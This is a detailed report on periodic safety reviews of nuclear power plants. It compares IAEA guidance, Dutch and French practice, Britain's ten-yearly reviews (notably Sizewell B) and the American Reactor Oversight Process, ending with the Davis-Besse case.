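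A regulator can also require different reviews at different intervals. According to ANVS, the operator of the Dutch power station at Borssele must review the safety of its operation every two years and carry out the full review every ten. This seems sensible, since staffing and procedures can deteriorate much faster than concrete structures do.

### The draft revision of SSG-25

The IAEA has drafted a replacement, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (DS535). The draft keeps the ten-year interval, the 14 factors and the global assessment, but adds two reasons for reviewing every ten years: lessons from major accidents at other sites and new information about hazards.

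The largest addition is a section on how to review a plant that has shut down permanently or is being dismantled. In 2013 the IAEA thought periodic reviews might not suit decommissioning. The draft also covers small reactors that a company installs as a series of modules. The company should not postpone a review just because it refuels rarely or replaces whole modules. If a site has several identical modules, the IAEA prefers one review for all of them, even if some have been running for less than ten years.

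The draft separates corrective actions, which a plant needs in order to comply with its existing licence, from improvements that would make it safer than the licence requires. This distinction should make it harder for a company to present overdue repairs as voluntary improvements. Under the draft, companies should also finish most improvements long before the next review and publish a summary of the results.

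In the global assessment, companies would have to consider whether they have practically eliminated event sequences that could cause a large or early release of radioactivity. The draft also calls for reviews to be "proportionate" as well as comprehensive. That could save a lot of work on minor matters, but a company could use the word to argue for a narrower review.

IAEA member states had until 28 November 2025 to comment on the draft of the new guide, according to the IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States*. In March 2026 the IAEA was still dealing with their comments, which is step 9 of its process; publication is step 14. It had apparently not published the new guide by the start of December 2026, so companies and regulators still use the 2013 version.

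### What binds states

SSG-25 makes recommendations, which rank below the IAEA's safety requirements. One of those requirements is that operators carry out systematic safety assessments throughout a plant's life, taking account of operating experience and significant new information. Even these requirements bind a country only if it writes them into its own law or licences, as the Netherlands has done for Borssele. A country can ask the IAEA to send experts to check its programme of reviews against the requirements.

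The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a treaty, so it binds its members. Article 14 requires them to ensure that operators carry out "comprehensive and systematic safety assessments" before construction and throughout a plant's life, and update the assessments as they learn more. It sets no interval for this and does not mention the 14 factors. Members report on their compliance and question one another at regular meetings, but the Convention provides no penalties.

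European Union law is stricter. A 2014 amendment to the Euratom directive on nuclear safety requires licence holders to reassess each installation at least every ten years. They must check that it complies with its design basis and identify further improvements, taking account of ageing, experience, research and international standards. The European Commission can take a government to court for failing to put the directive into effect. Britain left Euratom in 2020, so the directive no longer applies to it.

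The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, to which ONR belongs, also sets a maximum of ten years between reviews in its "reference levels" for existing reactors. Its members have committed to each other to bring these levels into their national rules. A regulator that ignored them would probably face criticism from the others but no legal action.

Britain therefore has a treaty duty to keep reassessing its plants and a political commitment to do so every ten years. The enforceable duty comes from UK licence conditions, and Parliament or ONR could weaken that duty considerably without breaking the Convention.

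The IAEA also accepts that a country may deal with new issues and standards continuously instead of through periodic reviews, if this achieves the same objectives. The United States has chosen this approach.

### Four reviews at Borssele

Borssele, on an estuary in the south-west of the Netherlands, has a single reactor that started up in 1973. Its operator, EPZ, completed reviews in 1993, 2003, 2013 and 2023.

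The first led to the most work. During a five-month shutdown in 1997, EPZ installed a second control room for emergencies, larger emergency generators and a reserve means of getting rid of heat, among other things. ANVS puts the cost of the programme at €200 million. EPZ's own account, in the European Nuclear Society's *Periodic Safety Review NPP Borssele reduced TCDF by a factor of 4*, puts it at around €250 million. (TCDF stands for total core damage frequency.)

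EPZ began collecting material for the second review in 1999. Its staff gathered more than 1,200 issues from colleagues, new regulations, studies of ageing and the plant's risk model. They selected 176 for further study and compared the costs and benefits of possible measures. In June 2005 the regulator agreed to the result, which included about 35 technical measures. EPZ carried out most of them in 2006.

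Some of the changes were simple. EPZ added a connection so that a fire pump could feed a back-up cooling system, and it extended the battery supply. It also raised the air intakes of its protected diesel generators, because climate change might bring higher seas and worse storms.

EPZ says that the review reduced the calculated core damage frequency by a factor of four. This figure comes from EPZ's own model of the plant, which EPZ also used to help choose the measures. If the model omitted a risk, a measure against that risk would not lower the calculated frequency, so EPZ could leave the risk unaddressed and still report a large reduction.

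In 2010 nine experts sent by the IAEA raised 134 issues with the model, of which 29 turned out not to apply and three were of high importance. *A Plant's Perspective on a Full Scope PSA Update* (Roose, Schoonakker and colleagues, 2014) describes how EPZ then revised the model. Using the Dutch authorities' method for assessing dikes, consultants calculated a much lower probability of flooding than earlier studies had. The calculated risk from floods could therefore fall without any physical change to the plant. The model did not cover earthquakes, although strong ones are rare in the Netherlands.

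During the second review, EPZ also extended the model to cover the first 72 hours after a fault instead of the first 24. This helped EPZ find weaknesses that would appear only on the second or third day, but it also changes the figures. If a pump fails on average once in 1,000 hours of running, it has about a 2.4% chance of failing within 24 hours and about a 7% chance within 72. A before-and-after comparison is fair only if both calculations use the same period.

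An extra pump or a higher air intake makes a plant safer even if the model's estimate of the improvement is wrong. The factor of four is therefore better evidence that EPZ found several useful measures than of how much safer they made the plant.

The third review produced 19 technical measures and four organisational ones, all of which EPZ has completed. EPZ is still carrying out the improvements from the fourth review. ANVS notes that the emphasis has shifted over the years from equipment towards organisation and procedures. One would expect this shift if EPZ had fixed the largest engineering weaknesses first, and it suggests that later reviews may reduce the calculated risk by less.

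### France's fourth reviews

EDF's French parent company runs 32 reactors of about 900 megawatts each. Because their designs are so similar, the company and the French regulator examine the common questions once and then review each reactor separately. This saves effort, but a mistake in the common part affects every reactor.

The fourth reviews matter most because EDF designed much of the equipment to last 40 years. In its report on them, ASN, then the French regulator, considered separately whether the reactors met their existing requirements and how EDF should make them safer. The first part included checks on the diesel generators' power and on the system that recirculates cooling water after a major leak.

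In February 2021 ASN set the conditions on which the reactors could run for another ten years, aiming to bring their safety closer to that of the newest French design. EDF's modifications include a way to spread and cool molten fuel under the reactor, so that it does not melt through the concrete base, and an additional system for removing heat from the containment building. A reactor built around 1980 would not have had either, so ASN expected these reviews to do more than confirm that the plants still met their original standards.

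The cost of the reviews is harder to determine. In 2020 EDF estimated that refurbishing its French reactors would cost €49.4 billion between 2014 and 2025. But that programme also covers the larger reactors, the replacement of worn-out components and improvements prompted by Fukushima. EDF would have had to do some of this work just to keep the reactors running, so periodic review accounts for only part of the cost.

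### How far to credit the review

*Evaluation and Analysis of A Few International Periodic Safety Review Summary Reports* (Chopra, Diercks and colleagues, 2013) is the best broad survey, though it is more than ten years old. It examines 14 assessments by regulators of reviews in nine countries. The work was for the American nuclear regulator, which wanted to know whether it could learn anything from them.

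Many of the technical problems were already familiar in the United States, but some were not. At Olkiluoto in Finland, a valve on a steam pipe failed because the permanent magnet that held it open had weakened with age, and seals on some emergency generators had become brittle. At Kori in South Korea, the regulator saw a need for a long-term plan to monitor whether radiation was damaging protective coatings inside the containment building.

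This information is useful to other plants, but it is weak evidence that reviews discover problems. The Finnish valve had already failed, so the reviewers were recording a known fault. Chopra and colleagues also found that the documents generally contained too little information about how much such problems mattered for safety. They saw only the regulators' assessments, not the companies' original reviews, and the assessments varied too much in content and detail to compare.

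Other causes also explain some of the improvements. EPZ made its first large modifications at Borssele after Three Mile Island, before its first formal periodic review. Its third review overlapped with European safety checks after Fukushima and with its application to run the plant for 20 more years. Many of the changes might have happened without the reviews.

A committee reporting to the Dutch government in 2013 was more confident. Dalton (2013), in *Borssele Meets Conditions For Continued Operation, Says Official Report*, writes that the committee placed Borssele well within the safest quarter of similar reactors in the EU, the United States and Canada. The committee attributed this partly to good original design, but more to improvement programmes since 1986 that resulted from periodic reviews. ANVS dates the first formal ten-yearly review to 1993, so some of the work the committee credited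 to periodic reviews seems to have come from earlier, less formal studies.

The most convincing evidence is a finding at Borssele that probably no incident or modification would have prompted. During the second review, EPZ noticed that the number of tanker ships carrying liquefied petroleum gas past the plant had gradually increased, though nothing had gone wrong at the plant itself. A leak could send a cloud of flammable gas towards the reactor, so EPZ installed igniters to burn off such a cloud before it arrived.

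## The ten-yearly review in Britain: procedure and results

The first clause of LC15, the licence condition behind the British review, requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for the "periodic and systematic" review of its safety cases. The next two clauses give ONR its usual power to approve parts of those arrangements. The ten-year interval comes from ONR's expectations, not from LC15 itself. Under ONR's June 2026 guide, the licensee chooses the interval and has to justify it, and ONR would not expect an interval of more than ten years without a robust justification.

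Once a licensee has written a ten-year cycle into its own arrangements, missing the date is a failure to implement them, and ONR can take enforcement action. The licensee can bring a review forward, perhaps to coincide with a major inspection, or ask to delay one, for instance because the plant is about to close and will need a new safety case anyway. An early review restarts the ten-year period only if it covers everything a normal one would, so that a licensee can't put off its next full review by checking a few systems.

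The fourth clause, LC15(4), lets ONR direct a licensee to carry out a review. ONR can set the review's subject, deadline and frequency, so it could order a review of flood protection alone, due within six months. ONR's *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors published in December 2025, notes that ONR rarely uses its formal powers under this condition. ONR regulates most reviews through derived powers, which the licensee has written into its own procedures.

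### From plan to decision

ONR's 2026 guide includes an example timetable for a high-hazard site. The licensee and ONR agree the actual dates for each review and should then keep to them.

| When | What the licensee does | What ONR does |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 years before submission | Completes its plan and timetable | May discuss the scope and what it expects |
| About 1 year before | Has identified the significant improvements and started work on them | Warns of problems it anticipates |
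| Submission | Submits the review with a progress report on improvements | May begin its own assessment |
| About 9 months after | Receives ONR's findings | Gives its findings, if it has assessed the review |
| About 1 year after (the "decision date") | Should usually have finished the necessary improvements, and confirms how it will deal with ONR's findings | Confirms its view of the review and its plans for regulating the plant |
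| About 15 to 18 months after | Continues any remaining work | May publish its assessment |
| About 3 years after | Confirms that all remaining work is complete, except where ONR has agreed otherwise | May publish a closing report |

The whole process takes about five years. If it stays on schedule, the licensee then has about five more years before it must complete the plan for the next review. A licensee that finishes its improvements several years late will still be working on one review when it starts another.

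ONR does not have to assess every review. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), which the 2026 guide replaced, allowed responses ranging from no assessment to a detailed study by specialists, depending on the hazard and how much the plant had changed. Under the same guide, inspectors were not to push a licensee into organising the review for ONR's convenience, because the people running the plant are supposed to be the review's main users.

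### What happens to a shortfall

Suppose a coastal power station has a sea wall built in the 1980s to keep out the worst flood expected in 10,000 years. The company is due to submit a review in January 2027. Using longer tide records and allowing for rising seas, its engineers calculate that water would now come over the wall about once in 2,000 years. The wall is in perfect condition but falls short of current standards.

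The company first grades the shortfall by its importance for safety and estimates the risk. If one such flood in 50 led to core damage, floods would contribute one chance in 100,000 per year to the core damage frequency, up from one in 500,000 in the old calculation. EDF uses three grades at Sizewell B, its station on the Suffolk coast. It must resolve a Category A issue by ONR's decision date. For a Category B issue, it sets a timescale that matches the issue's significance and shares that timescale with ONR. It handles everything else as normal business, according to its own priorities. The sea wall would probably be Category B. If the company put it in the lowest grade, the work would compete with routine maintenance for money and staff.

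The company then decides what it can reasonably do, using the legal test of weighing risk against cost. It might find that raising the wall would take three summers and cost £20 million, while flood doors on the buildings that house the emergency pumps would cost £2 million and take less than a year. Suppose that both pass the test. If the company wanted to refuse the wall, it could argue under the 2022 guide that:

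- the work is physically impossible or impracticable;
- the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit; or
- the benefit would apply only during normal operation, and the plant will close before the work is finished.

The last argument works only if the company has guaranteed the closing date. Even then it would be weak here, because a flood could still disable the cooling for spent fuel after the reactor had closed.

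Next the company has to justify running the station until the work is done. It could keep portable pumps on high ground and require operators to shut down the reactor when forecasters predict a storm surge above a certain height.

The doors should be in place by January 2028, the decision date. Under the 2022 guide, the company would have two more years, until January 2030, to build the wall, unless it could make a strong case for taking longer. It would manage the work as a modification under LC22 and could start without waiting for ONR's view of the review. Each year without a higher wall, there is a one in 2,000 chance that the sea will come over, so the chance is about one in 670 over three years and about one in 200 over ten.

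The company also has to consider how its shortfalls interact, because fixing one in isolation can make another worse. For example, another team might report that a large water pipe inside the pump building could burst. If it did, the new flood doors would trap the water around the pumps they were meant to protect.

### When the case or the review falls short

A company may be unable to show that its plant will be safe for the whole of the next ten years, most likely because the plant is ageing in ways that nobody has seen before. It can keep operating for a time if it has an adequate safety case for that period and a strategy for managing safety until a set shutdown date, and afterwards for any hazards that remain. ONR expects the strategy to cover engineering improvements, limits on how the plant runs, research, and arrangements for shutting down on time. Hunterston B, for example, ran for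 short operating periods without a long-term case.

Shutting down a radioactive waste store does not remove the hazard, so the review has to look ahead to the time when workers have removed all the waste. It also has to consider how long a replacement would take to build if the store deteriorated.

If a review is poor, the plant may still be safe, but the company has not shown that it is. ONR can withhold its acceptance and tell the company to redo parts of the work. It can also serve an improvement notice, direct a further review under LC15(4) or, in an extreme case, order the company to shut down the plant under LC31.

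If ONR declines to accept a ten-yearly review, the plant can keep running. A British site licence has no expiry date, and nothing in LC15 suspends the right to operate in this case. To shut the plant down, ONR would have to order it to stop generating electricity, and a badly written review is not in itself evidence of danger. The company therefore has less to fear from failing the review than one might expect.

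### Shorter reviews between the long ones

ONR expects several layers of review. In the 2022 guide, it normally expected licensees to carry out interim reviews every one to three years, checking the combined effect of recent modifications, incidents and staff changes and deciding whether the safety case needed updating. ONR (2026) lists an annual review of safety, security, safeguards and the environment at Sizewell B among its work in late 2025.

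Planned shutdowns allow further checks, because staff can reach equipment that is inaccessible while the reactor runs. Under LC30, the licence condition for these shutdowns, the operator may need ONR's consent to restart. ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) recommended consent after the station's 2026 shutdown, because competent people had done the work to the required standard and no outstanding issue prevented a restart. ONR has more leverage here than in the ten-yearly review, since the reactor stays off until it agrees, but it considers only whether the reactor is ready to run until the next shutdown.

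Licensees also review safety after incidents, including those elsewhere. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, EDF studied the flood risk at Dungeness B, a gas-cooled station on a shingle headland in Kent, and found the defences less robust than it had thought. EDF took the station off line for about two months in 2013 while it built a flood wall. A ten-yearly review might have led to the same wall, but possibly years later.

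A licensee can also run a continuous programme, reviewing each topic at a suitable interval over the decade. The licensee then finds problems earlier and avoids having to correct them all at once. ONR still expects a full review every ten years. The licensee can rely on the continuous work for that review, but has to bring the results together and look a decade ahead, which separate reviews of pumps, procedures and flood defences are unlikely to do.

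At its gas-cooled stations, EDF carried out interim "health reviews" of the safety case during the decade and used them as evidence in the third ten-yearly reviews. At Sizewell B, it did no such interim reviews and examined the safety case in depth once, at the ten-year point. ONR's inspectors later suggested that Sizewell B consider reviewing hazards more often. However, they had already found some of the same weaknesses in the reviews of the gas-cooled stations, so interim reviews are not enough if they are done badly.

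In their November letter to the Chancellor, industry leaders promised to move from periodic reviews to "continuous assurance". Under ONR's present guide, a company can spread the work over the decade but cannot drop the ten-yearly report. ONR would have to change its guidance before a company could do so, and the reviews of the gas-cooled reactors are a reason for it to be careful.

### The Magnox reactors and Trawsfynydd

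Britain carried out large reviews of this kind before it had a regular ten-year cycle. The designers of its first generation of power reactors, known as Magnox reactors, had expected them to run for roughly 20 to 25 years. As the oldest stations approached that age in the 1980s, the nuclear inspectors wanted the owners to justify running them longer, and the owners responded with "long-term safety reviews".

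Stations from the 1950s and 1960s lacked protection that was standard in later designs. The owners' improvements included back-up pumps to feed water to the boilers and further means of shutting the reactors down. Most of the stations then ran for much longer than their designers had planned. Calder Hall in Cumberland closed in 2003 after 47 years, and Wylfa on Anglesey closed in 2015 after 44.

Trawsfynydd, in north Wales, did not. Its two reactors had started up in 1965, each with a steel pressure vessel around its core. Radiation slowly makes steel brittle, and a brittle vessel can break suddenly, without stretching or leaking first. Magnox reactors had no containment building, so little would have held back the radioactivity if a vessel had failed.

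Nuclear Electric, the state-owned operator, shut both reactors in February 1991 amid doubts about the strength of the welds. It spent more than two years trying to show that the vessels were still sound, but the inspectors declined to accept the evidence available. In July 1993 it announced that the station would not reopen, because producing better evidence would cost more than the station could earn. The inspectors therefore never had to order a permanent closure.

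Something similar happened at Hinkley Point A in Somerset. Its owner stopped both reactors in the spring of 1999 to strengthen the plant after a periodic safety review. One restarted that September, but the owner shut it down again in December because of new uncertainty about the steel in the pressure vessels. In May 2000 the owner announced that the station would close for good.

The argument at both stations was long and expensive, but the reactors were shut down for most of it. The cases also show that safety is hard to separate from economics. Both stations were small and old. A larger or newer plant with the same doubtful welds would have had more future income to pay for tests and repairs, so its owner might well have persisted.

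### The gas-cooled stations

The seven advanced gas-cooled stations that followed the Magnox reactors have been through three rounds of review. The designers of the older of the seven had made no specific provision for earthquakes. During the first round, in the 1990s, the owners assessed how those older stations would behave in an earthquake and strengthened them. No incident at the stations would have prompted this work, since damaging earthquakes are rare in Britain.

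EDF carried out the third review of Hunterston B together with that of Hinkley Point B, a station of the same design. ONR accepted the result at the start of 2017. About 14 months later, an inspection at Hunterston found more cracked graphite than the safety case allowed, and one reactor was out of service for nearly two and a half years.

The review was still useful because it covered far more than graphite. Engineers already knew about the cracking and were managing it through separate safety cases and regular inspections of the core. But a favourable decision for ten years was little evidence that the reactor could run for even two. The shutdown inspections mattered much more than the ten-yearly review for a fault that develops this quickly.

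### Sizewell B's third review

Sizewell B started generating in 1995 and is Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor, the most common type worldwide. EDF began the station's third ten-yearly review in 2021, using the IAEA's method of 14 safety factors, and submitted it in January 2024. The review identified no Category A issues, 42 Category B issues and 295 issues of low significance. EDF concluded that the station was safe to run until at least 2035.

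ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) was much less favourable. ONR carried out 15 specialist assessments and judged the review adequate in 12 of them, including all the engineering subjects, management and human factors. It judged the review inadequate on fault analysis, internal hazards such as fire and burst pipes, and external hazards such as floods.

On fault analysis, EDF argued that the safety case from about 30 years earlier was still essentially fit for purpose, and that earlier reviews had compared it with the standards of their time. The inspector did not think this showed that EDF had considered modern standards. The inspector was right to reject the argument, since a company could use it to avoid ever repeating the comparison. EDF had also not shown whether the analysis still gave clear requirements for the plant's equipment and operators.

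The external hazards inspector found that EDF had not properly reassessed coastal flooding, heavy rain and high air temperatures. It had done little to consider climate change even for the next ten years, although it hoped to run the station until 2055. The implications for safety were unclear because EDF had not established how severe an event the station should now be able to withstand. The inspector also wanted EDF to consider why its review had missed problems with the safety case that came to light later.

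The problem with internal hazards was partly that EDF had not finished work from its second review. That review had given high priority to the risk of flooding from the essential service water system, which supplies cooling water to safety equipment. ONR had set the review's decision date at January 2015 and normally allowed two years from then to complete improvements. In January 2025, eight years after that limit, EDF still had not resolved the flooding recommendation and several other important ones.

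Subjects that passed also had problems. The chemistry inspector called the review adequate but found "significant shortfalls" and listed eight topics to follow up. ONR asked EDF to update the safety case for the casing of one reactor coolant pump, which had contained a repair since the start of its life, had only a small margin against fracture and was difficult to inspect. ONR also disagreed with some of EDF's grading. For example, EDF had treated updating its estimates of harm to people off the site as normal business, and the inspector thought this gave the work too low a priority.

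ONR made 16 findings in all. It called for better analysis, plans and procedures and did not directly order new equipment, although two of the plans concern the service water system and its pipes.

EDF's internal checks had not caught these weaknesses. Its own independent assessors had examined the review, and its nuclear safety committee had supported the work in November 2023. Both were supposed to challenge the company before ONR had to. The committee probably could not check the depth of every report, but it should have been able to notice that the review omitted part of the fault analysis.

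ONR concluded that EDF's arrangements under LC15 were inadequate. It decided to send an enforcement letter and to require EDF to resubmit its reports on fault analysis and hazards. Until EDF did, ONR could not judge whether the station was suitable for operation from 2025 to 2035. Its inspectors had found no immediate safety concern that would require a shutdown, so the reactor kept running. EDF accepted the findings and began investigating why it had not learned from similar criticism of its gas-cooled stations.

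EDF's next review is still due in January 2034, with a decision a year later. ONR planned an inspection by January 2028 to check whether EDF was dealing with shortfalls more promptly.

In October 2026 the chief nuclear inspector's annual report, quoted by nuclear-news, still mentioned "the need for periodic safety review improvements at Sizewell B". The report cited this, along with problems at Sellafield, Dounreay and Hartlepool, as evidence that the industry needs "stronger and more sustained delivery". EDF had submitted the review 33 months earlier. On ONR's illustrative timetable, EDF should by then have been about three months from completing all the resulting work.

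### Cost and paperwork

The UK government complains that nuclear projects are slowed by processes that add no safety. The complaint is about nuclear regulation in general, but it could easily apply to a review that took EDF about three years and then needed 15 assessments by ONR.

The cost of a review looks smaller when compared with the plant's income. Sizewell B produces about 1,200 megawatts, so if its electricity sells for £65 per megawatt-hour, it earns about £1.9 million a day at full power. A review costing £30 million, an invented but plausible figure, would take about 16 days of income every ten years. The resulting improvements may cost far more, but EDF has to make only those that are reasonably practicable, and it would have the same legal duty without a review.

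The complaint about paperwork is stronger. Nearly nine in ten of the issues EDF recorded at Sizewell B were of low significance, yet it failed to examine parts of the fault analysis. It might have done better to record fewer minor issues and spend the time on that analysis. But the remedy for the three failed subjects is more analysis, so anyone who wants shorter reviews has to say which parts the company could safely leave out. In its 2026 guide, ONR asks for a proportionate review but does not settle which parts those are.

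### Slow improvements

Delay is the most serious criticism, because a review makes a plant safer only when someone acts on it. EDF acknowledged that it had been too slow to act on the recommendations from Sizewell B's second review, but said that the remaining risk needed no immediate response and was lower than at the time of that review. It also described the outstanding work as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) improvements.

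That description weakens the defence, because the company has a legal duty to make any improvement that is reasonably practicable. Some work does take years, for example because a part takes a long time to make or because staff can reach the equipment only during a shutdown. But Sizewell B shuts down for refuelling about every 18 months, so EDF had roughly half a dozen opportunities to do such work in the decade after the second review's decision date.

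ONR also bears some responsibility. It could have served an improvement notice with a deadline, but in 2025 it was still tracking the most significant items as open issues. An enforcement letter ten years after the decision date is a mild response. ONR plans to inspect EDF's handling of shortfalls by January 2028, but such an inspection would have been more useful after the second review.

### Whether the answer is always to carry on

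A sceptic could say that the company writing the review always reaches the conclusion it wants. That company profits from the plant and rarely reports that the plant should close. EDF concluded from its review of Sizewell B that the station was safe for another ten years, but ONR found the review inadequate in three subjects.

One reply is that ONR's decisions are a biased sample. An owner that expects to fail has little reason to finish the review, so it closes the plant and gives cost as the reason, as at Trawsfynydd and Hinkley Point A. Counting only the reviews that ONR accepted or rejected would miss both stations. Even when ONR allows a plant to continue, the owner usually has to improve it first.

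These replies are convincing for old plants near the end of their economic lives, but less so for a plant that still has valuable years ahead of it. In July 2026, EDF and the government agreed terms for running Sizewell B until 2055, 20 years longer than originally planned. According to World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055* (2026), EDF will spend £800 million on refurbishment over the next 15 years, including new pipework, valves, pumps and monitoring systems. The agreement came 18 months after ONR said it could not yet judge the station's suitability even for the period to 2035.

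The agreement is commercial and does not bind ONR. The new equipment may also resolve some of the shortfalls. But ONR's next ten-yearly decision is due in January 2035, and if EDF spends the money evenly, it will have spent more than half by then. Refusing to let the station continue would mean writing off that investment and losing a large source of electricity that the government had counted on for another 20 years. ONR could reduce the pressure to let the station continue by using LC15(4), before EDF has spent most of the money, to require a review of whatever is most likely to limit the station's life, such as its flood defences or the parts EDF cannot replace.

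## The American alternative: indicators, graded findings and fixed responses

EDF left important recommendations at Sizewell B unresolved for eight years after ONR's time limit, and no rule obliged ONR to respond in any particular way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees more than 90 power reactors in the United States, tries to decide its responses in advance. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, in use since April 2000, companies report a set of indicators every three months. The NRC gives each inspection finding a colour based on how much it adds to the risk of an accident, and a published table sets out how the NRC will respond to the results.

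The Reactor Oversight Process grew out of industry complaints. After Three Mile Island the NRC enforced detailed rules more strictly, and companies said this distracted them from the problems that mattered most. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) recounts that by the mid-1990s Congress was demanding more objective criteria. According to the NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), critics at the time called the agency's rating system inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque.

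The old system also led to little action. It rated each reactor about once every two years, and a low score could put a plant on a "Watch List". Dresden, in Illinois, was on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years, according to *Reactor Oversight Process* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. The NRC also relied on fines, which often came long after the violation and cost far less than the repairs.

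### Cornerstones, indicators and inspectors

The NRC's *ROP Framework* divides safety into seven "cornerstones". Companies report 16 public indicators for the first six, but the NRC does not publish results for the seventh, which is security.

| Cornerstone | Aim | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Prevent faults that could start an accident | Unplanned shutdowns |
| Mitigating systems | Keep safety equipment ready to work | Performance of the emergency power supply |
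| Barrier integrity | Keep the fuel casing, cooling circuit and containment sound | Leakage from the cooling circuit |
| Emergency preparedness | Be able to respond to an accident | Staff performance in drills |
| Public radiation safety | Limit releases from the site | Releases that exceed set levels |
| Occupational radiation safety | Limit workers' doses | Lapses in controlling exposure |
| Security | Protect the plant from sabotage | Not public |

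Each indicator has fixed thresholds. For unplanned shutdowns, the NRC calculates a reactor's rate over the past year per 7,000 hours of operation (about 80% of a year). A rate of up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. A reactor that ran for 7,500 hours and shut down unexpectedly four times would score 4 × 7,000/7,500, or 3.7, and be rated white.

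The NRC originally set most of the boundaries between green and white so that about 95% of plants in the mid-1990s would have been green. White therefore means that a plant is doing unusually badly, even if it is still meeting its safety objectives. The higher thresholds depend more on risk, with yellow meaning a small loss of safety margin and red a significant one.

Indicators cover only part of what the NRC wants to know, so resident inspectors and visiting specialists examine the rest through a "baseline" programme, the minimum that every plant gets however good its results. The programme also includes checking the numbers that the company reports and reviewing how well it finds and fixes its own problems. At least two resident inspectors work at each plant, whereas ONR's site inspectors spent 21 days at Hartlepool in the first three months of 2026.

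### Grading a finding

When inspectors find that a company has fallen short, they first ask whether the failing is more than minor. If it is, they estimate its importance in what the NRC calls the significance determination process. For a fault in safety equipment, the usual measure is how much the fault added to core damage frequency, averaged over a year:

| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per year | Significance |
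|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

A single red finding therefore adds at least as much risk as the IAEA's safety advisers would allow an existing reactor in total. The NRC uses other scales for subjects such as emergency planning, where a failing does not change the chance of core damage.

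Suppose that an emergency cooling pump fails a routine test because a mechanic assembled it wrongly. With the pump working, the plant's core damage frequency is 0.00002 per year, and with the pump out of action it is 0.00006, an increase of 0.00004. The pump last passed a test 90 days ago. Nobody knows when it stopped being able to start, so analysts assume that this happened halfway through, 45 days ago. The finding therefore adds:

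0.00004 × 45/365 ≈ 0.000005

That is one chance in 200,000, so the finding is white. The same mistake by the mechanic would have led to a green finding if the pump had been out of action for only nine days, and a yellow one if it had been out for a little over three months.

The company can contest the estimate before the NRC makes it final. It might argue that operators would have had an 80% chance of noticing the failure and starting the pump by hand in time. If the NRC agreed, the figure would fall by four-fifths to just under one in a million, and the finding would be green. A green finding normally leads to no formal enforcement, only an entry in the inspection report and an obligation to fix the problem, so companies have good reason to hire risk analysts to make such arguments.

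### The action matrix

The NRC combines the indicators and findings every quarter and puts each reactor in one of five columns. In simplified form, the matrix is:

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | One or two white results in a cornerstone | The regional office adds an inspection of the cause and the remedy |
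| 3 | Three white results or one yellow in a cornerstone | The regional office carries out a wider inspection |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow ones, or a cornerstone that stays degraded | Headquarters joins in, and a large team examines the whole organisation |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | The reactor may not run |

Two white results in a cornerstone used to be enough to put a plant in the third column. The Commission raised the number to three about ten years ago, which made the matrix more lenient.

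The station with the faulty pump would move to the second column. The NRC would issue a notice of violation, and the company would have to explain in writing how it would correct the problem. Inspectors would then check that the company had found the cause, looked for similar mistakes elsewhere and fixed them. According to an older edition of the NRC's assessment manual, a finding normally counts for four quarters, so two more white findings in the same cornerstone within the year would move the station to the third column. In a similar real case, the NRC finalised a white finding in July 2026 at V.C. Summer in South Carolina over poorly planned maintenance of an emergency feedwater pump (Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* (2026)).

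American companies know in advance how the NRC will respond to a bad result, and people living near a plant can look up its colour ratings. ONR has no formula for its attention levels and offers neither of these benefits. The American system still leaves some room for judgement, because the NRC's manual (NRC, 2021) has a section on deviating from the matrix, and someone has to decide whether a failing is more than minor.

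That decision has been inconsistent. NRC staff acknowledge that the agency's regional offices recorded very different numbers of green findings, and that the gap peaked in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but the staff still thought the criteria were too open to interpretation and worried that the training's effect would fade as inspectors left.

### Davis-Besse

The most serious test of the process came two years after it began, at Davis-Besse, a pressurised water reactor in Ohio. The cooling water in such a reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks out and concentrates.

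In 2001, another American plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of its reactor vessel. The NRC then asked the owners of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor, but the agency settled for a shutdown in mid-February 2002. Its inspector general later found that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision.

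In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole in the lid beside it. Acid had leaked through the crack for years and eaten away more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage during the preceding year at about 6 in 1,000, about 60 times the threshold for a red finding.

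The station's published indicators had been green, and the NRC had been giving it only baseline inspection. One indicator covered leakage from the cooling circuit, but it counted only leaks whose source the company had identified. Nobody had found the source of this leak, and at less than a litre a minute it was also within the permitted limit for leaks of unknown origin.

A photograph from 2000 also showed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. Filters in the building's radiation monitors kept clogging with rust and boric acid, and staff repeatedly had to clean the air coolers. NRC inspectors knew about some of these symptoms but did not connect them. More indicators would probably not have helped much, because somebody still had to ask why the filters were full of rust.

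A ten-yearly review might also have missed the hole, which grew within a few years, but such a review also compares a plant with experience elsewhere. A nozzle leaked at the French station of Bugey in 1991, and EDF's French parent then began replacing its reactors' lids. A reviewer who took that seriously would have wanted the lid cleaned and the nozzles inspected closely.

After FirstEnergy reported the hole, the NRC graded the failure red, kept the reactor shut until March 2004 and later fined the company $5.45 million. It also ordered regular inspections of the lids of all similar reactors and told its inspectors to pay more attention to boric acid and small leaks.

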